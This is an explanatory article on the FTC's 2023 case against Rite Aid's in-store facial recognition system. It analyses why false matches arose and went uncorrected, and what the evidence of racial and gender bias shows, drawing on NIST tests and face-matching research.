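# The FTC's 2023 complaint against Rite Aid over facial recognition

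## The lawsuit and how Rite Aid's system worked

On 19 December 2023, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued the drugstore chain Rite Aid in the federal court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania, which covers the company's Philadelphia headquarters (*Federal Trade Commission v. Rite Aid Corporation*). In its complaint, the FTC (2023) alleged that Rite Aid had used facial recognition to look for suspected shoplifters and other wrongdoers, and that the system had wrongly flagged customers thousands of times. Employees acting on those errors allegedly followed customers, searched them, ordered them to leave or called the police. The FTC also alleged that Black, Asian, Latino and women customers were especially likely to be harmed. The commissioners had voted 3–0 to bring the case, according to an FTC press release issued the same day.

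The FTC is an independent US agency that enforces consumer protection and competition law. Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices in or affecting commerce." The FTC accused Rite Aid of unfair practices. Roughly, a practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits do not outweigh. No court decided whether Rite Aid's conduct met that test, because the two sides had already agreed to settle when the FTC filed its complaint. The FTC's account therefore remains a set of allegations, though parts of it overlap with what the news agency Reuters had reported three years earlier.

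### From the first pilot to the shutdown

According to WHYY's *Rite Aid banned from facial recognition tech use for 5 years*, the FTC said Rite Aid used the system in "hundreds of stores" from October 2012 to July 2020. The system became widely known on 28 July 2020, when Reuters published an investigation. The blog Awesome Capital reposted most of the text in *Rite Aid put facial recognition systems in hundreds of US stores* (2020). Roush (2020), in *How Reuters investigated Rite Aid's use of facial recognition*, quoted the reporter, Jeffrey Dastin, on how the investigation began. Dastin wanted to study one American use of the technology in depth and was curious about private companies when he heard that Rite Aid had a program. He kept going because early sources described one vendor's links to China and problems with another vendor's system.

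Reuters concluded that Rite Aid had installed facial recognition in about 200 stores over about eight years, more often in poorer and less white areas. The investigation drew on thousands of pages of internal documents from Rite Aid and its suppliers, interviews with more than 40 people, and visits to all 75 Rite Aid stores in Manhattan and central Los Angeles. Rite Aid confirmed the program's existence and scale, and said its purpose was to deter theft and protect staff and customers from violence.

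Reuters also named the vendors. Rite Aid first tried a system from FaceFirst, a company with American investors, at one Los Angeles store around 2012, and began deploying it in Philadelphia, Baltimore and other cities in 2013. In 2018 it began moving to DeepCam, which worked with a firm in China whose largest outside investor was a Chinese government fund. Reuters found no evidence that Rite Aid's data went to China, and neither of the FTC's two counts involves the link.

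The FTC did not name the "two third-party vendors" in its complaint. FaceFirst's chief executive, Peter Trepp, refused to discuss possible clients with Reuters, so Reuters' own evidence is the basis for identifying the vendors as FaceFirst and DeepCam. That evidence is fairly direct. During a Reuters visit to one store, a security agent scrolled through FaceFirst alerts, and some of the cameras that reporters saw elsewhere had serial numbers containing DeepCam's initials.

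Rite Aid and the FTC have given different reasons for the shutdown. Reuters had been in contact with the company since February 2020 and sent it the findings in July. In the week before publication, Rite Aid replied that it had stopped using the software, and it later said that all the cameras were off. The company attributed the decision partly to "a larger industry conversation" about facial recognition, and said its new leadership was reviewing practices across the business. The FTC alleged that Rite Aid stopped only after it learned that press coverage was imminent. Fortune (2023) also credited the Reuters investigation with prompting Rite Aid to end the program. The dates fit the FTC's account better but don't rule out the company's. The industry was discussing facial recognition that summer. Gizmodo noted at the time that IBM had just given up the technology and Amazon had suspended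 sales of its version to the police for a year.

The allegation about timing also helped support the FTC's legal basis for suing. The FTC sued under Section 13(b) of the FTC Act, which it uses to ask a federal court for an injunction, and pleaded that it had reason to believe Rite Aid was violating the law or about to do so. That was not obvious, because the system had been off for more than three years, so the FTC argued that Rite Aid might start using it again. It cited Rite Aid's years of use despite customer complaints and its delay in stopping, and added that the company still ran pharmacies and so kept the "means, ability, and incentive" to resume.

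### From enrollment to match alert

Rite Aid's facial recognition software compared two pictures and estimated whether they showed the same person. One picture came from a watchlist of what the company called "persons of interest." The FTC described two main grounds for adding someone to the list. Either Rite Aid believed that the person had committed or attempted a crime in one of its stores, or it had received a police "BOLO" ("Be On the Look Out") notice about the person. The FTC mentioned no requirement of an arrest or a conviction for the first ground.

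When a Rite Aid security employee suspected someone of stealing, the employee could create an enrollment, an entry in the watchlist. It contained a photograph and whatever information Rite Aid had on the person's first and last name, year of birth and alleged criminal or "dishonest" behavior. The photograph could be a still from the store's closed-circuit television, a picture from a facial recognition camera or a snapshot from a mobile phone. The FTC alleged that employees sometimes photographed a driver's license or other identity card, or took a picture of an image on a video monitor. Occasionally the image came from the police or a news report. The FTC said many of these pictures were of low quality.

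Rite Aid allegedly trained its store security staff to "push for as many enrollments as possible." The watchlist grew to at least tens of thousands of people, and the company generally kept their images indefinitely. The software also checked shoppers against enrollments from distant stores, so one made in Baltimore could set off an alert in Seattle or Los Angeles.

Reuters described cameras about half a foot long, hanging from the ceiling on poles near store entrances and in cosmetics aisles. They captured, or tried to capture, the face of everyone who came in or walked past, whether or not the person had done anything suspicious. The FTC called each of these pictures a live image. The software compared it with the enrollment images and produced a confidence score, a number rating how likely two pictures were to show the same person. If the score exceeded a threshold that Rite Aid had chosen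 in consultation with its vendors, the system sent out a match alert.

The system sent alerts to phones that Rite Aid had issued to store staff. An alert generally showed the enrollment image, the live image and an instruction, but not the match's score, so employees had to judge the match by comparing the two images. If the threshold were 80 out of 100, for example, matches scoring 81 and 99 would have looked the same on the phone. (These numbers are invented because the FTC published none.) Rite Aid told employees to carry out the instruction if they believed the match was accurate. According to Gizmodo, the company assured Reuters that the system relied on "multiple layers of meaningful human review."

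The FTC listed these instructions, which varied with the reason for the enrollment:

- "Approach and Identify"
- "Observe and Provide Customer Service"
- "Pharmacy Patient – Escort to Pharmacy"
- "911 Alert" or "Potentially Violent – Notify Law Enforcement and Observe"

A "911 Alert" meant that employees should call 911 and report that a potentially violent or dangerous person had entered the store. Most enrollments carried the first instruction, "Approach and Identify," under which employees were to approach the person, call out the name in the enrollment and ask the person to leave. If the person refused, they were to call the police. Because the instruction depended on why Rite Aid had enrolled someone, employees were to treat a weak match to a given enrollment the same way as a strong one.

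The FTC alleged that Rite Aid did not tell customers it used facial recognition, and that it instructed employees not to reveal the system to customers or the media. Rite Aid had told Reuters in February 2020 that customers were informed by signs in its stores and by a written policy posted on its website that year. Reporters found no notice in more than a third of the stores they visited that had the system. This undercuts the company's claim, but it also suggests that the other stores had some kind of notice, which is hard to reconcile with the FTC's allegation. Even a clear sign at the door would not have told shoppers that they had matched an entry on a watchlist, or whose entry it was.

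### The two counts and the settlement

The FTC brought two counts against Rite Aid Corporation and a subsidiary, Rite Aid Hdqtrs. Corp. In Count I, it alleged that Rite Aid used facial recognition on customers "without taking reasonable steps to address the risks" of harm from false positives, which are match alerts for customers who were not the enrolled person. It did not argue in that count that a shop may never scan its customers' faces. The FTC asked the court for a permanent injunction and any other relief the court found just, but did not specify a sum of money.

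Count II concerns how Rite Aid oversaw the security of personal information it shared with other companies. In 2010 the FTC had accused Rite Aid of carelessly handling personal information, after television stations and other news outlets found pharmacy labels and job applications in open dumpsters behind its stores in at least seven cities. Rite Aid settled by accepting an order to run a comprehensive information security program, which included vetting the outside companies that received personal data and binding them by contract to protect it. In 2023 the FTC alleged that Rite Aid had broken this order. Rite Aid had given personal information to more than 420 service providers since January 2017, and the FTC alleged that on numerous occasions the company had assessed their security by phone or in meetings without keeping proper records, or signed contracts with few or no security requirements.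 The FTC treated these failures as a second unfair practice.

The FTC filed a proposed settlement along with the complaint. According to the agency's summary, the settlement would bar Rite Aid from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years. Rite Aid would also have to delete the images it collected through the system and any algorithms or other products developed from them, and direct third parties to do the same. Other terms cover any automated biometric system (one that analyzes faces, voices, gait or other bodily traits) that Rite Aid might later use for security. The company would have to post clear notices in its stores, tell people when it enrolls them or acts against them because of a match, investigate complaints and answer them in writing, and delete biometric data within five years. According to an FTC post for businesses, Rite Aid would need solid proof of a system's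 accuracy before using it, and would have to shut it down if it had reason to believe that errors were contributing to a risk of harm. The settlement would also require a new data security program, outside assessments and a yearly certification by the chief executive.

Judge Kelley B. Hodge entered the agreed order on 26 February 2024, and on 5 March the FTC replaced its 2010 order to match, in *In the Matter of Rite Aid Corporation*. The FTC's final order runs for twenty years. It gave Rite Aid 45 days to destroy the photos and videos and anything derived from them "in whole or in part," and required the company to swear under penalty of perjury that it had done so. Rite Aid would have to review any future watchlist at least once a month and remove every entry that had produced two or more false results. Before deployment, it would also have to test the system under realistic conditions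 and measure whether its error rate differed by race, sex, age or disability. These requirements correspond to the failures the FTC alleged, which Rite Aid neither admitted nor denied when it accepted the order.

"We fundamentally disagree with the facial recognition allegations," Rite Aid said in a statement printed in Levy's *Rite Aid reaches settlement with FTC over use of facial recognition*. The company described the system as a pilot program in a limited number of stores and said it had stopped using the technology before the FTC's investigation began. It did not dispute Count II in the statement, and promised to keep improving its information security.

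By then, Rite Aid had fewer resources to fight the case than most defendants. It had filed for bankruptcy on 15 October 2023 because of debt, weak sales and hundreds of lawsuits over its role in the opioid crisis, according to Fox Business' *Rite Aid closes down all remaining stores after bankruptcy*. The FTC could still pursue its case because bankruptcy law exempts a government agency's enforcement actions from the usual freeze on lawsuits. Rite Aid emerged from bankruptcy in 2024 as a private company owned by its lenders and filed again in May 2025, with about 1,245 stores left. The last store closed in October 2025, more than three years before the ban on facial recognition was due to expire.

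## Why the system made false matches and why they went uncorrected

### Signs of error in the alert data

The FTC alleged that Rite Aid never measured how often its match alerts were wrong. The agency's evidence of false matches comes mostly from data on alerts between December 2019 and July 2020, when store employees recorded thousands of false positives even though they recorded no outcome for most alerts.

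The FTC inferred further errors from where and when alerts occurred. More than 5,000 alerts went to stores over 100 miles from the store that had created the enrollment. The FTC called these "likely" false positives, since distance alone doesn't prove an error when people travel. More than 2,000 alerts came so close in time to a distant alert for the same enrollment that one person could not plausibly have set off both. For example, an enrollment from a Los Angeles store produced over 30 alerts in New York City and Philadelphia between February and July 2020, each within 24 hours of an alert in California. One person could fly across the country in a day but is very unlikely to have done so 30 times in six months. One alert in such a pair may be correct, so the 2,000 may not all be errors. The groups overlap, so adding them would count some alerts twice.

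A few enrollments caused an unusually large number of alerts. One produced over 900 in five days, in more than 130 stores from New York to Seattle, a majority of the stores using the system. Employees asked some customers to leave because of these alerts.

Another enrollment came from an image that employees at a store in the Bronx uploaded on 16 May 2020. By July it had generated over 1,000 alerts, more than 99 percent of them in or near Los Angeles. At least four times, it generated alerts in both New York and California within 24 hours. Employees recorded an outcome for fewer than 3 percent of the alerts, and every recorded outcome was "Bad Match." The enrolled person can't have caused more than a few of the other alerts, because the system was generating about 14 a day.

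According to the FTC, the enrollment in the Bronx example accounted for nearly 5 percent of all alerts in the period, so the whole chain produced somewhat more than 20,000 alerts in about ten weeks. Across the roughly 200 stores that Reuters counted, that is one or two alerts per store per day. At that pace, the chain would produce about 1,400 alerts in five days, so the enrollment with 900 alerts generated more than half of a normal five-day total. The FTC presumably chose its worst examples, and they are weak evidence about a typical enrollment.

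### Why a large watchlist multiplies errors

Each time a customer walked in, the software compared the live image with tens of thousands of enrollments, and every comparison was another chance for error. Let f be the false match rate, the probability that pictures of two different people score above the threshold. A single comparison then correctly produces no match with probability 1 − f. If errors are independent, a customer who is not on a watchlist of N enrollments gets through all N comparisons without a match with probability (1 − f)^N. The customer's chance of at least one false match is therefore:

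1 − (1 − f)^N

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tests facial recognition algorithms, uses this formula. NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates* also gives a simpler approximation, N × f, for when f is much smaller than 1/N. In that range, doubling the watchlist doubles the number of false alerts.

Suppose the watchlist has 30,000 entries (N) and the software makes one false match per 30 million comparisons (f). These numbers are illustrative, because the FTC published neither the false match rate nor the exact size of the watchlist. Each visitor then has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of a false match, so a store with 1,000 visitors a day gets about one false alert a day. Suppose also that 1 visitor in 2,000 is on the watchlist and that the system catches 80 percent of those people. The store then gets 0.4 correct alerts a day (1,000 × 1/2,000 × 0.8),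 so about 70 percent of its alerts are false. Most alerts are false even at this low error rate because so few visitors are on the watchlist.

On the same assumptions, a pilot with 300 enrollments would give each store a false alert about once every 100 days. A company could easily conclude from such a pilot that the system worked, then see false alerts rise a hundredfold as the watchlist grew. Sharing enrollments nationwide also increased false alerts. If each store had checked visitors against 3,000 regional enrollments instead of 30,000, false alerts would have fallen by 90 percent, and the store would have missed only offenders from other regions.

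The formula may not describe Rite Aid's software exactly. Most search algorithms compare faces one pair at a time, as the formula assumes, but NIST noted that a significant minority do not. Some adjust their scores so that a larger watchlist does not raise the false positive rate. The FTC did not say which kind Rite Aid's vendors used.

### Why poor images break the formula

The formula assumes that errors are independent and that every enrollment has the same small chance of a false match. The Bronx enrollment doesn't fit these assumptions. If 20,000 alerts had been spread evenly across 30,000 enrollments, each enrollment would have averaged fewer than one alert.

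Poor images can explain the difference. Modern facial recognition software turns each face into a list of numbers, called an embedding, which works like a position on a map. Two clear photographs of the same person land close together, and photographs of different people land far apart. *Harnessing Unrecognizable Faces for Improving Face Recognition* (Deng, Xiong and colleagues, 2021) found that blurred faces gather in one place, whoever they show. The researchers took 10,000 face images and damaged a tenth of them with blur, low resolution, rotation or obstructions. When they grouped the images by their embeddings, the damaged ones formed a cluster more than a hundred times larger than any other. A bad picture of one person can therefore match bad pictures of many strangers. *Probabilistic Face Embeddings* (2019) had reported the same kind of error, false acceptance of low-quality pairs.

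One bad enrollment can cause repeated false alerts wherever cameras produce similarly bad live images. Averaging f hides this problem because most enrollments may cause almost no errors while a few cause hundreds. A customer who resembles an enrolled person may also trigger a new false alert on every visit.

But poor image quality doesn't always increase false matches. Cuellar, To and Mehrotra (2026), in *Accuracy and fairness of facial recognition technology in real-world, low-quality police images*, searched for degraded computer-generated faces in a database of 167 clear ones. False positives were most common when the searched images were near their original quality, and generally became rarer as quality fell. The paper also cites work by Pangelinan and colleagues, who found that degrading both the searched and the enrolled images can raise false positives substantially. Both results fit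 the clustering that Deng and colleagues described, since a blurred face is placed close to other blurred faces but far from clear ones. Rite Aid's case is more like the second experiment, if the FTC is right that its enrollments were often poor and its cameras often produced blurry pictures.

False matches also become more common as faces turn away from the camera, as NIST scientist Patrick Grother showed in a June 2026 talk, *Face Recognition*. He reported that, with suitable photographs, current algorithms could find a 2004 portrait among those of 12 million other people. Rite Aid used older software and, allegedly, much worse pictures.

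### Untested software and ignored image rules

Rite Aid could have discovered many of these problems by testing the system. The FTC alleged that the company tested neither vendor's technology before deploying it, and didn't ask the first vendor whether anyone else had. Rite Aid tried the first system in a few stores but did not measure the rate of false alerts. By the time it changed vendors, it knew or should have known that false matches were common, yet it allegedly neither sought nor received any evidence that the second system was accurate.

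Both vendors disclaimed accuracy in writing. The first vendor's contract offered no warranty for "the accuracy and reliability of the product" in recognizing faces and rejected responsibility for any misidentification. At least some of its alerts also put the "entire risk" of poor performance on the user. The second vendor's alerts described each match as "PROBABLE" and advised discretion. Software companies often disclaim liability, so the wording doesn't prove that either product was bad, but it left Rite Aid with no promise of accuracy to rely on in place of its own tests.

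The company knew that image quality mattered. Its first vendor warned, "Without good quality photos, an enrollment is not useful." Rite Aid adopted rules requiring even lighting, a neutral expression, no glasses and a face turned straight toward the camera, with both ears equally visible. But according to the FTC, it regularly enrolled people who were looking away, wearing hats or glasses, or standing in glare or poor light. One employee told a vendor that most of the facial recognition camera images added to the database were inadequate. The cameras did not adjust to changing daylight, and many incidents happened at night, when the pictures were worst.

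The image-quality rules were hard to meet in a store because people suspected of stealing rarely face a security camera with their glasses off. Enforcing the rules would have meant rejecting many enrollments, which conflicted with Rite Aid's push for more. A bad image could cause false alerts within hours. A Rite Aid executive complained to a vendor that an enrollment uploaded earlier that day had already caused "dozens of false alerts." That enrollment included an instruction for employees to contact the police.

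### Why employees could not reliably catch the errors

Rite Aid relied on employees to reject false matches by comparing the two pictures in an alert. Company policy called for one to two hours of training, but the FTC alleged that in nearly all cases Rite Aid had no record that employees had received it. Training materials often covered only how to use the website and app and how to add enrollments. They mentioned false positives briefly or not at all, and did not explain how to compare faces or judge whether a live image was good enough to use. Some employees used the system without authorization.

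People often make mistakes when they compare unfamiliar faces. White, Kemp and colleagues (2014), in *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching*, asked passport officers to compare photographs with people standing in front of them. The officers accepted 14 percent of the photographs that showed somebody else. They did no better than students on a separate test, and their accuracy was unrelated to experience or training. The task is harder when software has already selected people who look alike. White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, asked participants to search for a target among similar faces that an algorithm had picked from a large passport database. Participants made errors more than half the time with adult faces, and officers who used the system every day did no better than students.

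A larger watchlist makes these lookalikes more convincing. Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues (2026) studied this effect in *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images*, using police-style lineups of six photographs. Each test lineup included the closest lookalike software could find among 500, 5,000 or about 24,000 mugshots. Participants picked the wrong person more often, and felt surer of the choice, when the lookalike came from a larger collection. They worked from memory, whereas Rite Aid's employees could see both pictures, so the size of the effect may differ.

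A computer's answer can also change what people think they see. Fysh and Bindemann (2018), in *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, labeled pairs of faces as the same or different people and found in three experiments that wrong labels made viewers less accurate. Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, tested 129 people on 78 difficult pairs. Participants saw each pair for two, five or ten seconds, gave an answer, and then saw the answer of a simulated system that they knew was right 92.3 percent of the time. Their accuracy rose from 65.3 to 78.9 percent, still well below the system's. When the system was wrong, its advice made them less accurate. They switched to the wrong answer in a third of these cases when they had first guessed, and in about 7 percent when they had felt certain. The system made only six errors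 per participant, so the figures for those cases are less precise than the overall result.

Rite Aid's employees generally saw the system's verdict without a confidence score, which may have made them more likely to accept false matches. Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024), in *Automated face recognition assists with low-prevalence face identity mismatches*, gave one group of participants the software's similarity score and another group only "match" or "mismatch." Both groups improved at telling faces apart by about the same amount, but those who saw only the verdict were more inclined to answer "match" and were overconfident about the pairs for which the software's result was least certain.

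None of these experiments took place in a drugstore. Participants in the last two used accurate systems, while Rite Aid employees who saw many bad alerts may have learned to doubt them. According to the FTC, employees complained about false alerts from enrollments at distant stores and labeled thousands of matches as wrong, but they also acted on many alerts that were probably false. When the instruction was to observe a customer or provide service, employees recorded asking the customer to leave more often than observing them.

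The research also suggests that an extra hour of training in comparing faces would probably not have solved the problem. Teaching employees that alerts were often wrong, and requiring another check before they acted, looks more promising. The FTC's example of such a check was looking at a customer's identification. Rite Aid's procedure was to call out the name in the enrollment, but by July 2020 most enrollments had no first or last name. Employees recorded thousands of cases in which they asked customers to leave because of a match to a nameless enrollment. Even with a name, the check was weak, because a shoplifter has good reason not to answer and a stranger has no reason to answer to somebody else's name.

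### Unrecorded outcomes and bad enrollments

Rite Aid could have learned from false matches if it had tracked them. According to the FTC, the first system had no way to record what happened after an alert, and the company did not set up its own procedure for doing so. The later system let employees "resolve" an alert by marking it as a bad match or noting what they had done. Rite Aid's policy required them to resolve every alert, but from December 2019 to July 2020 they left about two thirds unresolved.

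The company also left enrollments active after they caused many apparent errors. Employees near Seattle created an enrollment in November 2019 that produced hundreds of alerts from December to July. Fewer than 10 percent of the alerts were in or near Seattle, while over half were around New York City and a quarter were around Los Angeles. Employees recorded no outcome for most alerts, but when they did record one, they chose "Bad Match" more than three quarters of the time. In several cases, mostly in New York, employees followed the enrollment's instruction to watch customers more closely.

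An enrollment from Norfolk, Virginia, also created in November 2019, produced hundreds of alerts, mostly around Detroit, New York City and Philadelphia. Within about 24 hours, it set off alerts in Los Angeles, Detroit and Mount Vernon, New York. Employees reported more than 100 bad matches for it but also barred some customers from stores because of other alerts that were probably false.

Rite Aid could have found these enrollments even with imperfect records. A list of enrollments ranked by number of alerts would have put the Bronx image at or near the top, and a simple check for alerts on both coasts within a day would also have caught it. Under the two-error limit in the FTC's final order, the Norfolk enrollment could not have reached 100 reported bad matches.

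It is impossible to calculate what share of alerts were false, because two thirds of them have no recorded outcome. Suppose half of the alerts with a recorded outcome were false. The share among all alerts could then be anywhere from 17 percent, if every unrecorded match was correct, to 83 percent, if every one was false. The alerts with recorded outcomes are also not a random sample. Employees resolved fewer than 3 percent of the alerts from the Bronx enrollment, although most of those alerts were almost certainly false. Employees had to judge matches by eye, so the outcomes they recorded could also be wrong. Calculating the chance that an ordinary customer would set off a false alert would also require the number of people the cameras scanned, which the FTC did not publish.

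## What the evidence of racial and gender bias shows

The FTC's allegation that Black, Asian, Latino and women customers were especially likely to be harmed combines two claims, that Rite Aid scanned some groups more often because of where it put the cameras, and that the software was more likely to misidentify members of some groups on each scan. Either alone would produce unequal harm. A group scanned twice as often per person will get twice as many false alerts per person, even if the software is equally accurate for everyone. The evidence for unequal scanning is much stronger than the evidence for unequal accuracy.

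### Where Rite Aid put the cameras

According to the FTC, about 80 percent of all Rite Aid stores were in plurality-White areas, where White people are the largest single racial or ethnic group. But about 60 percent of the stores with facial recognition were in plurality non-White areas. Those areas therefore had 20 percent of all stores and 60 percent of the equipped ones, while plurality-White areas had 80 percent of all stores and 40 percent of the equipped ones. A store in a non-White area was about six times as likely to have the system:

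(0.6 / 0.2) ÷ (0.4 / 0.8) = 3 ÷ 0.5 = 6

In a chain of 1,000 stores with 100 systems, this would put systems in 60 of the 200 stores in non-White areas (30 percent) and 40 of the 800 in White areas (5 percent), a ratio of 6. The FTC gave only approximate percentages. If each is off by up to two points, the ratio could be anywhere from about 5 to 7.5.

The gap between individual shoppers was probably smaller, because people of every group shop in both kinds of area. Suppose that 70 percent of customers are non-White in the non-White areas and 30 percent are in the White areas, and that all stores are equally busy. In the 1,000-store chain, about 14 percent of non-White customers would then shop at an equipped store, compared with 7 percent of White customers. A sixfold difference between stores becomes a twofold difference between people. (The FTC published no data on who shopped where, so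 the 70 and 30 percent are invented.)

Some of the difference comes from Rite Aid's preference for big cities. Most of the stores with facial recognition were in and around 11 places, including New York City, Los Angeles, Philadelphia, Baltimore and Detroit, and the FTC alleged that Rite Aid gave priority to "urban" areas and to stores along public transportation routes. Big cities have more plurality non-White neighborhoods than the suburbs and small towns where many other drugstores are. The FTC alleged that Rite Aid never considered whether its criteria would affect minority groups more than others, but did not allege that it picked stores by race.

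Reuters' survey avoids much of this problem by comparing stores within the same two cities. As Gizmodo reported, journalists found facial recognition in 33 of the 75 stores they visited in Manhattan and central Los Angeles between October 2019 and July 2020. In poorer areas, 17 of 25 stores had it (68 percent), compared with 10 of 40 in wealthier areas (25 percent). Reuters could not clearly classify the areas around the other ten stores, six of which had the system. Even if all six were in wealthier areas and the other four were in poorer ones, the rates would still be 59 percent in poorer areas and 35 percent in wealthier ones.

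Gizmodo reported that stores in areas with large non-white populations were also several times as likely to have the cameras, but it gave no counts for race. Income and race overlap in both cities, so the survey can't show which mattered more. It also doesn't rule out that Rite Aid chose these stores because they had more shoplifting, though their customers would have faced the same extra scanning either way.

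The pattern may go back to the start of the program. Reuters analyzed a 2013 planning document that listed 65 stores for the first large rollout, and 52 of them (80 percent) were in areas where the largest racial or ethnic group was Black or Latino. This evidence is less direct than the survey because someone with access to the document read it aloud to a reporter. Reuters confirmed that some of the stores later got the system but did not check them all.

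### What the confidence scores show

The FTC's case that the software misidentified some groups more often rests mainly on confidence scores. Match alerts were "significantly more likely" to have low scores in plurality-Black and plurality-Asian areas than in plurality-White areas, and for enrollments with typically feminine names than for those with typically masculine ones. Low-scoring alerts were more likely to be false. The FTC concluded that false matches were especially likely for customers who were Black, Asian or women.

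This inference is reasonable because pictures of two different people seldom get a very high score, so most false matches should fall just above the threshold. If the software confuses members of one group more often, that group's alerts should include more low scores. But the same pattern could have other causes, and the FTC published too little to rule them out.

The complaint did not give the size of the differences or define a low score. "Significantly" can mean "by a lot," or it can mean that a difference is too big to be due to chance, and with thousands of alerts even a small difference passes that test. For example, suppose two groups have 10,000 alerts each, and 20 percent of one group's alerts and 22 percent of the other's have low scores. That difference is statistically significant. But if 80 percent of low-scoring alerts and 40 percent of the rest are false, the overall share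 of false alerts is 48 percent in the first group and 48.8 percent in the second, which hardly matters. If half of the second group's alerts had low scores, 60 percent of its alerts would be false, a much more important difference.

The scores also describe alerts, so they don't measure an innocent customer's risk of a false match. If two stores each scan 1,000 innocent people and get two false alerts, that risk is the same in both. But if one store also gets eight correct alerts, because more enrolled people come back to it, and the other gets two, then a fifth of the first store's alerts are false, compared with half of the second's. To compare risks, the FTC would have needed the number of people scanned and the number of false matches in each group. It reported neither, and employees had left most alerts without a recorded outcome.

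Scores could also have been lower in stores in Black and Asian neighborhoods, whatever the customers looked like, if the camera and lighting problems that the FTC alleged were worse there. Poor lighting can lower the scores of correct matches too. NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, a page that tracks how algorithms perform on different groups, gives underexposed pictures of dark-skinned people as a reason why software fails to recognize the right person. Some low-scoring alerts for Black customers may therefore have been correct matches in bad light. Whether the camera or the algorithm was at fault makes little difference to a customer wrongly asked to leave, but it determines what Rite Aid needed to fix.

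Neighborhood is only a stand-in for race, since the FTC had no published data on the race of the customers who set off alerts. First names are a stand-in for sex, and they belonged to the enrolled person rather than the customer. Most enrollments had no name, so the comparison by sex covers only people whose names Rite Aid had learned, and they may not be typical.

The FTC alleged both more scanning and lower scores for Black and Asian customers, but only lower scores for women. It reported no score difference for plurality-Latino areas, so its claim about Latino customers rests on where the cameras were located. More scanning leads to more false matches, but it isn't evidence that the software was worse at recognizing Latino faces.

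The FTC stated the finding about neighborhoods more strongly in its press release than in its complaint. The press release said that the technology was "more likely to generate false positives" in plurality-Black and Asian communities than in plurality-White ones. In the complaint, the FTC presented data on low scores and inferred the higher rate of false positives from them.

### The mismatched woman and other individual cases

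One example in the FTC's complaint comes from an internal Rite Aid investigation. The system alerted employees that a Black woman in a store matched an enrollment image, which employees described as showing "a white lady with blonde hair." They called the police and asked the woman to leave before realizing that the match was false. The FTC alleged that even after results like this, Rite Aid did not change its policies to address the risks to customers based on their race and gender.

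One incident can't show that the software was less accurate for Black women in general. The errors that researchers discuss as demographic bias mostly involve confusing people within the same group, so this one isn't typical. A match between two women who looked so different suggests a bad image or some other malfunction. The match is better evidence that human review failed, because an employee who compared the two pictures carefully should have noticed the difference at once.

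Other accounts are harder to interpret. An employee at a store in a Black neighborhood of Detroit told Reuters that the first vendor's software "doesn't pick up Black people well," and that wearing a similar headband could be enough to cause a hit. The first remark seems to describe missed matches, and the second seems to describe false matches. FaceFirst's chief executive said that Reuters' information contained "extensive factual inaccuracies" and didn't come from credible sources, according to Gizmodo.

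Several customers told Rite Aid they believed racial profiling had led to stops based on false matches. One wrote that "[E]very black man is not [a] thief." Such complaints show how customers experienced the stops, but not whether the error began with the software, the employees who chose whom to enroll, or those who decided whom to confront.

### What independent tests show

NIST's tests make the FTC's inference more plausible. For a study published in December 2019, while Rite Aid's system was still running, NIST used 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people, drawn from the State Department, the Department of Homeland Security and the FBI. Explore AI Ethics (2019) reproduced the main findings. In good-quality application photographs, false positives were most common for West African, East African and East Asian people and least common for Eastern Europeans, and rates differed between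 countries by up to a factor of 100. In US police photographs, American Indians had the highest false positive rates, and rates were also elevated for African American and Asian people. Women had more false positives than men across algorithms and datasets, but this gap was smaller than the racial one.

There were important exceptions. Several algorithms developed in China had low false positive rates for East Asian faces. Some of the most accurate algorithms for searching a database had differences between groups too small to detect. *The Critics Were Wrong*, a defense of facial recognition by the technology think tank ITIF, emphasizes this last result.

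More recent results are similar. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) describes a test in which algorithms searched a database of about 350,000 people for matches to photographs of women and men born in Eastern Europe, West Africa, East Asia and South Asia. NIST set each algorithm's threshold so that about 1 in 500 Eastern European women who were not in the database would get a false match. In one example, East Asian women got false matches about 200 times as often as Eastern European women. In another, no group's rate was more than about three times that of Eastern European women.

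In June 2026 Grother showed an example from the same kind of test in which 1 in 16 searches for East Asian women produced a false match. He also reported that NIST's continuing tests, which compare faces one pair at a time, still found differences between groups for most algorithms.

His separate figures for Central America bear on the FTC's claim about Latino customers. With one algorithm, pictures of two different young men born in Mexico matched about once in 2,600 comparisons, compared with about once in 24,000 for men born in Poland. This makes a higher error rate for Latino customers possible, but the FTC offered no such evidence about Rite Aid.

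### Why the watchlist's makeup matters

False matches depend on who is on the watchlist as well as on the algorithm, because software mostly confuses people of the same sex and similar ancestry. NIST illustrates this with a database of 20,000 women and 80,000 men. In its example, the software falsely matches two women once in 100,000 comparisons and two men once in 10 million, and never matches a woman with a man. The expected number of false matches per search is then:

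- For a woman: 20,000 × 1/100,000 = 0.2
- For a man: 80,000 × 1/10,000,000 = 0.008

If 1,000 women and 1,000 men walk past the camera, the system produces about 200 false matches for women and 8 for men, although women make up only a fifth of the database.

The makeup of a watchlist can also create a racial gap in false matches. If the software were equally accurate for everyone but the watchlist contained four times as many Black people as White people, a Black customer would get about four times as many false matches as a White one. The location of Rite Aid's cameras may have affected its watchlist because employees enrolled people they suspected in their own stores. If most enrollments came from stores with facial recognition, the watchlist probably contained a larger share of Black, Asian and Latino people than Rite Aid's customer base did nationwide. These groups would then have faced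 extra risk both because they were scanned more often and because they were compared with more people who resembled them. The FTC published nothing about the racial makeup of the watchlist, so the size of this effect is unknown.

### Why the tests don't reveal Rite Aid's error rates

NIST and Grother both cite Rite Aid as an example of false positives in practice, but they rely on news coverage and the FTC's account rather than on tests of the company's system. Their own results can't fill in the missing numbers, because a range from 3 to 200 times is too wide to apply to an algorithm that the FTC did not identify. NIST also warns that the figures from its database search don't apply to databases with a different mix of people.

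The groups also differ. NIST used country of birth as a stand-in for ethnicity and chose countries with little recent migration from other continents. West Africans are not the same population as Black Americans, and the database search had no Latin American group.

NIST's pictures were also much better than Rite Aid's. NIST searched with posed, well-lit portraits, and its 2019 study included no images from video surveillance. Poor pictures could widen or narrow the gaps between groups, depending on the algorithm, and NIST says researchers have yet to establish when each happens.

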